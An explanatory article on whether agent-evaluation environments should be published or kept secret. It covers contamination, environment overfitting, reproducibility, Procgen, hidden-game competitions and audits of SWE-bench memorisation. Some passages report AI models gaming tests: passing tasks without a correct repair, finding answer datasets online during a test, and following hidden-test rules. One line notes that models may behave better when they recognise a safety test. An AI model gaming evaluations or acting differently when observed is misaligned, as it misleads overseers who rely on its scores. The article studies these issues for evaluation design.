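# Secret and Published Environments in Multi-Agent and Agentic Evaluations

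## What an agent evaluation contains and which parts can be hidden

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that acts. The system, called the agent, is usually a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, click through a website or make moves in a game. The evaluator puts the agent in an environment (the rules, starting state, tools and any other agents), gives it a goal, and then judges what it did. Researchers use these evaluations to compare models, and regulators have begun to rely on the results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to run evaluations but offers little guidance on how to do so.

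The builder of an agent evaluation must decide how much of it to publish. Publishing the environments lets anyone check the test, but developers can then tune their agents to it, and it can end up in models' training data. Keeping the environments secret makes scores harder to inflate, but outsiders must take those scores largely on trust. There is no settled practice for this. In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

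### One repair, from task to grade

An older kind of benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key, and a program counts how many of the model's answers match. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic benchmarks as requiring the model to complete a task from end to end and the grader to judge open-ended results, such as a set of edited files, rather than a letter from A to D. Mistakes also carry over, so a bad edit at the third step is still in the files at the thirtieth.

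Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a small task in which the agent must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The task is the bug report and the criteria for success. The environment is a copy of the repository (the project's folder of code) from before the repair, with everything the code needs to run installed. The harness is the software that shows the model the report, carries out its commands and returns the output. The model searches for the login code, opens a file, changes some lines and runs the program, and it may break something and try again. The trajectory is the full record of these observations and actions.

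In this example, the grader then runs two tests, one with an empty password and one with a missing value, and the repaired system must reject both. The grader checks the code rather than the agent's closing message, which may say that the bug is gone. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which is judged by whether the reservation exists in the database.

Real tasks of this kind mostly follow the method of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez and colleagues, 2023), which collected code changes that developers had made to public projects and that came with new tests. It restored each project to its state before the change and kept a case only if the developers' fix made at least one failing test pass. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) pairs these "fail-to-pass" tests with "pass-to-pass" tests, which catch a repair that breaks something else. It also tells the agent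 which function names the tests expect, because a sound repair that used other names would otherwise fail.

An agent can pass a task without making a correct repair. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software developers had screened for quality. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) accordingly treats a pass as an operational outcome and not as a complete measure of whether the issue is resolved. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, with single-run scores varying by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A published score therefore describes how a model performed in a particular harness on a particular occasion.

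### Adding a second agent

When a bug report is vague, an evaluation may let the agent question the person who filed it. Evaluators rarely have people available for thousands of attempts, so a second language model plays that person. Anthropic describes this arrangement in τ²-bench, a test set covering retail support and airline booking, in which one model plays a customer while the agent handles the case.

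The simulated reporter is now part of the test. An accurate account of what happened makes the repair easy, while a mistaken one can send the agent to the wrong file, even though the repository is the same. If the evaluator replaces the model behind the reporter with a newer one, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, calls the agent being scored the focal agent and the co-players that the evaluator supplies the background population. An evaluator can publish the whole environment and keep only the background population secret.

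### The separate parts

Each part of the repair test can be open or closed on its own.

| Part | In the repair example | What publication allows |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The bug report | Readers can judge whether the task is fair; models can train on it |
| Environment code | The repository and its installation | Outsiders can run agents in the same world, and practise there |
| Random seeds | Numbers that fix chance events, such as the order of incoming logins | A rerun starts from identical conditions, which a developer can also prepare for |
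| Co-players | The model and instructions behind the simulated reporter | Outsiders can recreate the conversation, or learn how to steer it |
| Answers | The original developers' fix | Others can check that the task is solvable; an agent can copy the fix |
| Grader | The two password tests | Others can find gaps in the tests, and exploit them |
| Harness | The software that carries out the agent's commands | Others can test different models on equal terms |
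| Trajectories | The log of every command and edit | Readers can see how the agent got its result, and usually what the task was |
| Scores per task | Pass or fail on this bug | Readers can recompute the average and see where agents fail |

Some evaluators publish parts of an evaluation and withhold the rest. Deng and colleagues bought private code from start-ups and publish agents' results on it but not the code itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) came with compact score summaries but not the roughly 700 megabytes of execution logs behind them. An environment is hard to separate from its trajectories, though, because a full trajectory shows the files the agent read. An evaluator who wants to hide an environment must also hide or heavily edit its trajectories.

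In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a test more coarsely, into content and design. Content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the formula that combines individual results into one score. Design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They favour private content with public design, and cite the SAT, the American college admission test, as a precedent. Its questions are confidential, but anyone can read its specifications and validation studies.

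The scoring formula counts as content because developers can optimise for it. Truong and colleagues use the example of Chatbot Arena, where visitors supply prompts and vote between two models' replies. The prompts keep changing, but the rating formula is fixed and known, which gives developers a reason to optimise for the Arena in particular. Their scheme comes from question-and-answer tests and has no obvious place for trajectories, which are records of a test but can also reveal its content.

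### Levels of access

Most existing evaluations fall into one of four levels of openness. In a fully public evaluation, everything is available, including the answers and the grader. Deng and colleagues released 731 of their 1,865 problems this way. Papers on coding agents often use the term "hidden tests" even at this level, for tests that the agent cannot see while it works but that its developer may be able to download.

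At the next level, the tasks are public but the evaluator keeps the answers secret. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this "label protection" and lists it among the defences against contamination. It works better for question lists than for agent evaluations. A game shows players whether they have won, so publishing the environment also reveals the answer. The method works for agents only where someone can judge the result outside the environment, as when a developer submits a repaired program for grading.

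Semi-private tests are unpublished but are sent to other companies' servers, because many leading models run only there. The term comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle and game benchmarks. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires the companies to agree to retain no data but still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". The code from start-ups in SWE-Bench Pro also fits this description, because the benchmark's makers ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on it, though they do not use the term.

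A fully private test stays with the evaluator and a few trusted parties, so the agent has to run on their systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keeps one set of games fully private for a prize competition. Deng and colleagues hold back 858 problems for later checks, but these would become semi-private as soon as they passed through a model company's servers.

### Contamination and overfitting

Secrecy is meant to guard against two different faults. Contamination is exposure of the model to test material, in training or during the test, that raises its score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes, and the password bug can illustrate all of them:

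- Direct: the model trained on the test item itself, bug report and fix.
- Derivative: the evaluator wrote a private task from a public bug report, and the model trained on that report.
- Temporal: the model trained on later release notes that explain the repair.
- Distributional: the task is new, but the model has met so many bugs of the same pattern that it can skip the reasoning the test was meant to measure.
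- Acquired: the agent finds the fix during the run, in the project's version history or on the web.

Keeping the test item private prevents only direct exposure to it. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used the scheme on published documents, their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Environment overfitting means tailoring an agent to the environments used for testing, at the expense of those it is meant for. It can happen without any leak, for example if a team tries twenty versions of its harness, keeps the one that scores best on the benchmark, and repeats this for a year. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how selecting methods on a popular benchmark in this way leads to overfitting, even when developers act in good faith. Isolation and clean training data help against contamination, but detecting overfitting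 requires testing the agent in environments that played no part in its development.

The two can be hard to tell apart from scores alone. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports results on newer bugs from projects used in SWE-bench and from other projects. The best agent fixed 22.96% of the bugs from SWE-bench projects and 18.89% of the rest, even though the other projects were smaller and generally simpler. The paper presents this gap as a sign of overfitting. Models that had seen more of the famous projects' code in training would produce the same gap, and separate runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified can also differ by four points.

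### Three kinds of reproducibility

Checking whether a result is reproducible can mean any of three things. One is running the same agent again in the same environment, which takes more than the task files. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) asks benchmarks to report environment and grader versions, prompts, budgets, random seeds and the number of trials, among other things. Even then, the agent will take a different path, because language models choose their output partly at random. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study electricity grids, therefore counts a result as reproducible if repeated runs give statistically stable scores, even if the transcripts differ.

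Another check is to reanalyse the records without running any agent. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) describes a test program that saves the task list, the traces and the summaries, so that anyone holding the files can recompute every reported average. Reanalysis can reveal arithmetic errors and, with full trajectories, grading errors, but it cannot show whether the agent would succeed again.

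The most demanding check is to try to reproduce the finding in new environments built to measure the same thing, as researchers did for SWE-bench using newer bugs.

Terms for these checks vary. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from newly collected data. By these definitions, reanalysis checks reproducibility, and testing in new environments checks replicability. A rerun falls between the two because it uses the same code but produces new data. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, find the Academies' usage too strict. They call a study reproducible if independent investigators can reach the same conclusions by following its documentation, whether through the same outcome,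 the same analysis or the same interpretation.

What outsiders can do depends on the level of access:

| Access | Rerun the same test | Reanalyse the records | Repeat on new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Yes, while the model version remains available | Yes, if the evaluator released the records | Yes |
| Public tasks, hidden answers | They can run the agent; only the evaluator can score it | Only in part: they cannot check verdicts against the answers | Yes, with their own answer key |
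| Semi-private | No; the evaluator can, at the price of further exposure | Only what the evaluator releases | Yes, if the design is public |
| Fully private | No; only the evaluator and its trusted parties can | Only what the evaluator releases | Yes, if the design is public |

The last column depends on the test's design. An outsider who knows what a secret test measures and how its makers built it can create a rival version without seeing any of its tasks.

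Many evaluators also publish a small open set beside the closed one, and outsiders can do all three checks there, but the results apply only to the open set. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but cautions that some of the models were released after the games and may have been trained on them. It adds that the same agents' performance on the semi-private and fully private games "remains unknown".

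## Open and secret distributions of environments

Researchers worried about over-familiar test environments well before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, they compared methods on a few public simulators, and some suspected that rising scores mainly reflected growing knowledge of those simulators. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) modelled the problem in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* and compared three ways of running a test, one of which depends on secrecy.

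### A designer who wants the best score

The model has two parties, a designer who builds an agent and an evaluator who tests it in a series of independent trials. Each trial yields a number, and the evaluator uses these numbers to estimate a property of the agent, usually its average score. The designer is self-interested and submits whichever agent will score best, even if it would do badly anywhere else. Whiteson and colleagues think most bias is unintentional, and they do not accuse researchers of cheating. They want a test that even a selfish designer could not manipulate, so that honest designers can stop worrying about their own biases.

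Readers value a score on a toy simulator mainly as evidence about a wider range of conditions, which the paper calls the target distribution. According to the paper, reinforcement learning is especially prone to environment overfitting because a simulator supplies unlimited data. The designer can keep trying new learning rates, starting values and ways of representing the world until almost nothing about the test is uncertain.

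Mountain Car is the paper's extreme example. In this standard exercise, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must learn to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Researchers already know the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions), so a designer could submit a "learning algorithm" that starts with this policy and never changes it. It would outscore every method that has to learn, because those methods lose reward while learning. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, says that this winner cannot learn and would fail catastrophically on almost any other task.

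Whether specialisation is a fault depends on the agent's target distribution. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, where a designer customises an agent to the target distribution and gives up performance outside it, from overfitting, where the designer customises the agent to the test and gives up performance on the target. If the target is flying helicopters in all weathers, a controller that can fly only helicopters is well fitted, but one that works only in the test's wind conditions is overfitted.

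### Three ways to run the test

The paper's remedy is to test the agent in many environments drawn from a distribution. It defines a generalized environment as a pair, G = (Θ, μ), where Θ is a set of environments, each with its own complete rules and rewards, and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. The evaluator draws an environment for each trial and summarises the agent's scores across all the trials. The researchers first developed the idea for a helicopter task in the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, in which the agent had to hover near a fixed point in a wind whose velocity changed from trial to trial. Θ was the set of possible winds, and no single prepared set of movements would suit them all.

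**The open procedure** makes G public. The designer can draw as many practice environments as they like and train in them for as long as they like. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. This protects against environment overfitting because tailoring the agent to any one environment does not help with the next. Nothing about G needs guarding, so designers can run the test themselves and compare results years apart. (They could also redraw until they got a flattering result, unless they committed to the random seeds in advance.)

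The weakness of the open procedure is that G may only approximate the target. Someone setting up the helicopter test, for example, may have limited information about typical winds. A designer who knows G exactly can then build an agent that excels in G's winds but does poorly in real ones. Whiteson and colleagues call this "uncertainty overfitting". The designer has exploited the evaluator's guess about the target instead of building an agent that allows for errors in that guess.

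Under **the secret procedure**, the designer does not know G, the distribution of environments. The designer receives a fixed set of tuning environments, and the evaluator tests the agent on different draws from G. Many distributions could have produced the tuning environments, so the safest course is to build an agent that would do well under all of them. The evaluator does not need a formula for G. A supply of example environments is enough, much as people test image classifiers on collections of photographs without defining the distribution of all photographs.

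The designer cannot run this test, so Whiteson and colleagues call for a neutral, trusted third party to run it. They think this is feasible for a competition, in which one group guards the hidden material and tests every agent at about the same time. They consider it "probably infeasible" for comparing agents over the years, because the material would have to stay hidden throughout.

Keeping the distribution G secret prevents the designer from exploiting its errors but does not correct them. If the hidden G contains only light winds, an agent that crashes in a gale can still get a high score.

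**The meta-generalized procedure** is meant to give the same protection without secrecy. The evaluator publishes a distribution over generalized environments, written H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is the set of possible Gs and τ gives their probabilities. Suppose each G describes the weather at one airfield, and H describes how airfields differ. In each round, the evaluator draws an airfield and the agent flies there on many days. The agent can learn about both the airfield and each day's wind, and to score well over many rounds it must cope with every kind of airfield. Merging all the days into one distribution would not test this, because days at the same airfield resemble each other.

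Anyone can run the open procedure. It protects against uncertainty overfitting to the extent that H captures the evaluator's uncertainty about the target, though a designer can still tailor an agent to H. It also needs many more trials, and the paper warns that the number could be prohibitive. The paper recommends the secret procedure for competitions and the open one for tracking progress over time.

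### The tile-coding experiments

Whiteson and colleagues compared three versions of tile coding to show that testing on many environments can reveal something that a single benchmark hides. Tile coding divides the range of a quantity, such as the car's position, into cells, so that the agent can learn one value per cell instead of one for every possible position. The designer must give ordinary tile coding the range beforehand. The adaptive version starts without the range and spreads its fixed memory over the values the agent has encountered so far. This ability is of no use on a single benchmark, because the designer can find the range by experiment and type it in.

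The researchers built three generalized environments from the standard exercises Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. Each draw changed how much random noise disturbed the agent's actions and whether the starting state was fixed or random. It could also stretch, shift, invert or bend the quantities the agent observed. The researchers compared the adaptive agents with a baseline that used one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and with a "cheater" that received the correct range each time.

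For each of the three families, the researchers tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning environments, with 70,000 time steps per trial. They then ran the best combination once in each of 100 new environments. The adaptive agent beat the baseline in all three exercises, with differences significant at the 5% level, and roughly matched the cheater.

To check whether averaging had misled them, they also counted how often one agent outscored another in the same environment. Averages can mislead because reward scales are often arbitrary. Mountain Car deducts one point per step, but if it deducted a thousand, it would dominate any average that included it. Within each exercise, the counts ranked the three families in the same order as the averages. When they pooled the exercises, however, the adaptive agent with the highest average did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than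 another adaptive agent. An evaluator who draws from very different environments therefore has to choose the scoring formula carefully, whether or not the environments are secret.

The paper presents this as a proof of concept and states that the distribution was designed to favour the adaptive method. The experiments support testing on many environments instead of one. They provide no evidence about secrecy, because none of them hides G from the designer or measures how much an agent gains by exploiting a mistaken G.

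### What fresh levels can and cannot replace

Procedural generation, in which a program builds new game levels from random numbers, made the open procedure practical on a large scale. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games with public source code. Its standard test of generalisation trains an agent on 500 levels of a game and tests it on the game's full distribution of levels.

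The researchers found heavy memorisation. Agents trained on small sets of levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games the gap closed only after training on as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order, roughly as in older benchmarks based on Atari games. They became competent over the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

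Fresh levels can therefore serve one purpose of secrecy, because an agent cannot have memorised a level that did not exist when it was trained. Outsiders can also generate as many new levels as they want. But every level comes from the same program, so anything the program leaves out is missing from all of them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose developers are building an agent to solve mazes, and one in five of the mazes it will eventually face has a locked door that needs a key. The public generator varies the walls, the size and the exit, but its author forgot to include locked doors. Agent A solves 95% of the mazes without locked doors and none of the mazes with them, while Agent B solves 90% of both kinds.

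| | Mazes without doors | Mazes with doors | Score on fresh public mazes | Score on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 0% | 95% | 76% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The target score is 0.8 times the score without doors plus 0.2 times the score with them. For agent A that is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 0 = 76, so the public test overstates A's ability by 19 points and ranks the two agents in the wrong order. Drawing more mazes from the public distribution would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of 95% more precise. A's measured score would usually fall within about four points of 95% with 100 fresh mazes, and within half a point with 10,000.

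Hiding this generator would not correct the score either, because A would still score 95% if the secret generator produced no doors. Secrecy helps only if it changes what the developer does. A developer who can inspect the generator knows that work on doors will not raise the score, while one who cannot may prepare for doors in case they appear, and so submit something closer to B.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found something similar in experiments on Procgen games, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in generated mazes. The mazes varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, they always placed a coin at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the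 coin was elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level. New levels from the training generator would have revealed neither fault, because going to the usual place and going to the reward looked the same in every level.

The amount of variety the generator needs is hard to predict. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level taught the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

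### Competitions with hidden games

Competition organisers have hidden whole games, not just new levels. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, grew out of dissatisfaction with contests built around a single game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu et al., 2018) describes a simulated car racing competition that ran for more than five years, in which the entries became faster through more and more engineering specific to that race. The new competition was meant to make such engineering impossible by testing every entry on games its developers had not seen.

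The organisers wrote the games in a compact description language for two-dimensional arcade games and grouped them in sets of ten, with five levels per game. They published some sets for practice. Each year they kept a validation set and a test set on their own server. Developers could submit entries to the validation set before the deadline and see a preliminary ranking, with the names of the games removed. The organisers chose the winner based on results from the test set.

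This is close to the secret procedure, and the main burden was writing new games. Every event needed them, because reusing a test set would have defeated the purpose of hiding it. The 2015 championship alone had three rounds, each with a different hidden set. By the time of the survey, the collection held 120 single-player and 60 two-player games.

One entry, YOLOBOT, won four of the eight single-player planning contests the survey lists, each on a different test set. It chose among several sub-agents according to the game. Repeated wins on unseen games are better evidence of breadth than repeated wins on one racetrack. Still, all the games shared a description language and a small set of possible actions, and agents could simulate their moves before making them. The wins show that YOLOBOT could handle new games of this family.

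A hidden level can also be too similar to a public one. In the 2018 contest for learning agents, the organisers published two levels and kept three secret for each of three games. Their sample agent scored 61.5 on one secret level of the first game, and −1 and 0.3 on the other two. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that the level with the high score closely resembled one of the training levels.

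In the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, competitors trained agents in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and food, which they could arrange in any way they liked. The organisers rebuilt experiments from animal psychology in this arena and kept all the tests secret until the end so that nobody could train on them. They wanted to prevent practice on similar tasks as well as memorisation. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) explains that in research on animals, the behaviour of interest is usually how the animal responds when it first meets a type of maze, so practice on similar mazes would spoil the experiment. By that standard, even new mazes from a public generator are unsuitable tests, because the agent has already practised on mazes of the same type.

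The hidden set had 300 tasks in three variants each, 900 in all. A later paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), reports that many entries solved individual tasks but that overall performance was low compared with humans. It also reports where newer agents would have finished among 64 places, based on their results on the test set. Dreamer-v3, a newer learning method, would have come 25th, and an agent that acted at random would have come 60th. These comparisons are possible only because the test remained available after the competition, but they are no longer on equal terms, because the people running the newer agents had access to the tasks and the original competitors did not. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) used 40 of the tasks to compare language models with children and with the competition's best entries.

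Organisers of the Melting Pot and Concordia contests in 2023 and 2024 applied the same idea to hidden co-players.

### How hiding the rules changes effort

Economists have studied a more general form of the problem, in which people adapt to the rules used to judge and reward their performance. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea that uncertainty encourages broad preparation to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examination would cover.

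Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. One task takes the worker less effort than the other, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, the worker may put all their effort into the easier one. They prove that if pay is a weighted sum of the two results, no menu of announced schemes can get both kinds of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

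The employer can instead announce a coin toss. Heads, the first task will count for more; tails, the second. The toss takes place after the work is done. A worker who has neglected one task might now lose badly, and one who dislikes risk will spread effort to avoid this. In the simplest version only the chosen task counts. If the worker still puts effort into both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is then

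gap = ln(λ) / (rβ),

where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, r measures the worker's dislike of risk, and β is the size of the reward. Doubling the dislike of risk halves the gap. A worker who does not mind risk at all ignores the coin and does only the easier task.

Truong and colleagues apply this to AI by analogy. The worker becomes a model developer, and the tasks become the categories of a benchmark whose final weights are unknown. The analogy requires several assumptions. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced scheme is better for the employer if any of these holds:

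- the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or the worker finds both equally easy;
- the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to produce effort on both tasks;
- the employer's wish for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for one task.

The assumption about risk is doubtful for large AI developers, who enter many models in many tests and can tolerate an unlucky draw. The result also depends on pay being a simple weighted sum. According to the paper, an employer using more complicated formulas could match the benefit of the coin toss openly and at lower cost.

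Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, reach a related result for pass-or-fail decisions. In one of their examples, half the candidates are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and an unqualified candidate can give up 0.5 in utility to look qualified. Under any deterministic rule, the examiner is right only half the time. For example, if the rule passes everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified candidates disguise themselves and pass too. If the examiner instead passes everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who do not, the disguise raises a candidate's chance of passing from 0.5 to 1. That gain is worth no more than the 0.5 given up, so no one uses the disguise. The examiner is then right about all the qualified candidates and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

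This works only if the examiner keeps the promise. Once every candidate has come undisguised, the examiner could do better by dropping the lottery and failing all the unqualified ones. Candidates who foresee that would not trust the lottery. The model also assumes that preparation never makes anyone more qualified.

The randomness in both papers is public, although they are sometimes read as arguments for secrecy. The worker knows the coin and the two pay schemes, and the candidates know the odds of the lottery. Only the outcome is hidden, so both cases are closer to the open procedure, with a published G and fresh draws, than to a hidden G. Braverman and Garg reject keeping the rule secret as impractical, because information leaks over time. An earlier paper in the same field, *Strategic Classification* (2015), notes that outsiders can often infer a secret rule from its results.

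Such guesswork can also hurt the evaluator. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a bank that hides its rule for granting loans. Applicants infer the rule from the cases of people they know and change their behaviour to suit their guess, in ways the bank cannot predict. The paper defines the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. The price can be negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduces errors. It can also be large even when the guesses are nearly right, because applicants change just enough to meet the threshold they imagine, so a small mistake about the threshold affects many of them at once. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who estimate the current rule from past ones,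 much as a developer might prepare for this year's hidden test by studying last year's. In that setting, hiding the rule raises the upper bound on how many mistakes the decision-maker could make.

The case for publishing is strongest when preparation produces real ability. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires on two criteria: a skill that makes people more productive, and a marker that talented people happen to have but that anyone can easily fake. While the marker is secret, it helps talented applicants stand out, so they invest less in the skill. Once the firm publishes its criteria, everyone fakes the marker, and talented applicants have to distinguish themselves by the skill. In some conditions the firm ends up with more productive employees, even though the marker no longer helps it identify talent. The applicants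 are often worse off, because the skill is hard to acquire.

None of these models was built for AI developers, but they support the same conclusion as Whiteson and colleagues, that the choice between an open and a secret distribution depends on whether work on the published test also improves the agent on the target. If it does, the developer is fitting the agent to its purpose, and the evaluator should want more of that work. For example, adding locked doors to the public maze generator would give developers a reason to teach their agents to use keys. But if the generator always put the exit in the same corner, publishing it would give them a reason to build agents that head for that corner.

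## How publication changes what an agent's score means

An agent's score on a published test can rise because the agent has improved at the work or because it has obtained information about the test. That information may come from the model's training data, a web search during the test, files left in the environment, or a developer who has tuned the harness to the published tasks. A model that recognises a published safety test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Most of the measurements concern SWE-bench and its successors, whose tasks come from public software projects.

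### Test material in training data

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 screened bug repairs it had published in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

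OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked anything they flagged. They found material faults in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). That percentage does not apply to all 500, because selecting problems that a strong model struggled with likely over-represents faulty ones. If the other 362 were all sound, the share for the whole set would be about 16%.

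In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

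Faults like these make memorized knowledge more useful to a model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which the project's release notes confirm. A model without that knowledge would have had to guess the name.

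OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions in models from three companies. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. GPT-5 could see the reference solution, so a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model could recall. The examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

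OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgments, had identified 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers had identified 249. The reasons were over-strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete work pass, rather than contamination.

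Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) also tested for memory, in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, by setting models a problem they should not be able to solve without it. They gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet the text of a bug report, without the code or a list of file names, and asked which files the repair would change. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named every edited file for 65% and 63% of the issues. On 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection that also draws on popular Python projects, they did so for 12%.

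Part of this contrast probably comes from the size of the repairs. When naming at least one edited file counted as correct, the models scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on BeetleBox, which is still a wide gap but much less than a fivefold one. This suggests that BeetleBox repairs tend to change more files, which makes a complete list harder to give regardless of what the model remembers. When the models also received the list of file names, they found at least one edited file about as often in a batch of issues from January 2025 as in SWE-bench Verified.

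Some models also state rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out from the command line. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests enforce a range of notes for each voice that the instructions do not mention. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four ranges when asked to list its instructions for this task. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges, so this case alone could be a well-informed guess. But in ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, the model stated rules found only in the hidden tests on nine tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. The exact rates are uncertain because an automatic judge made these counts from a single attempt per task. In an earlier audit, which the paper partly replicates, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that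 it contradicted a hidden rule, and the newer model kept following the hidden rule.

The same paper found whole test sets in the training data of some base models, which have not yet been trained further to act as assistants or agents. The researchers let four public base models keep writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older set of programming exercises, including reference solutions and, in one case, the original typing error. When the researchers marked every leaked example wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. The 20 benchmarks are question lists and programming exercises rather than agent tasks, but an agent built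 on such a model has been exposed to the same leaked problems.

### Answers found during the test

A model with clean training data may still look up the answer while it works. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han and colleagues (2025) tested web-searching agents on three well-known benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Leaks can also be milder. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only which benchmark a question belongs to, pages that give away some of the question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

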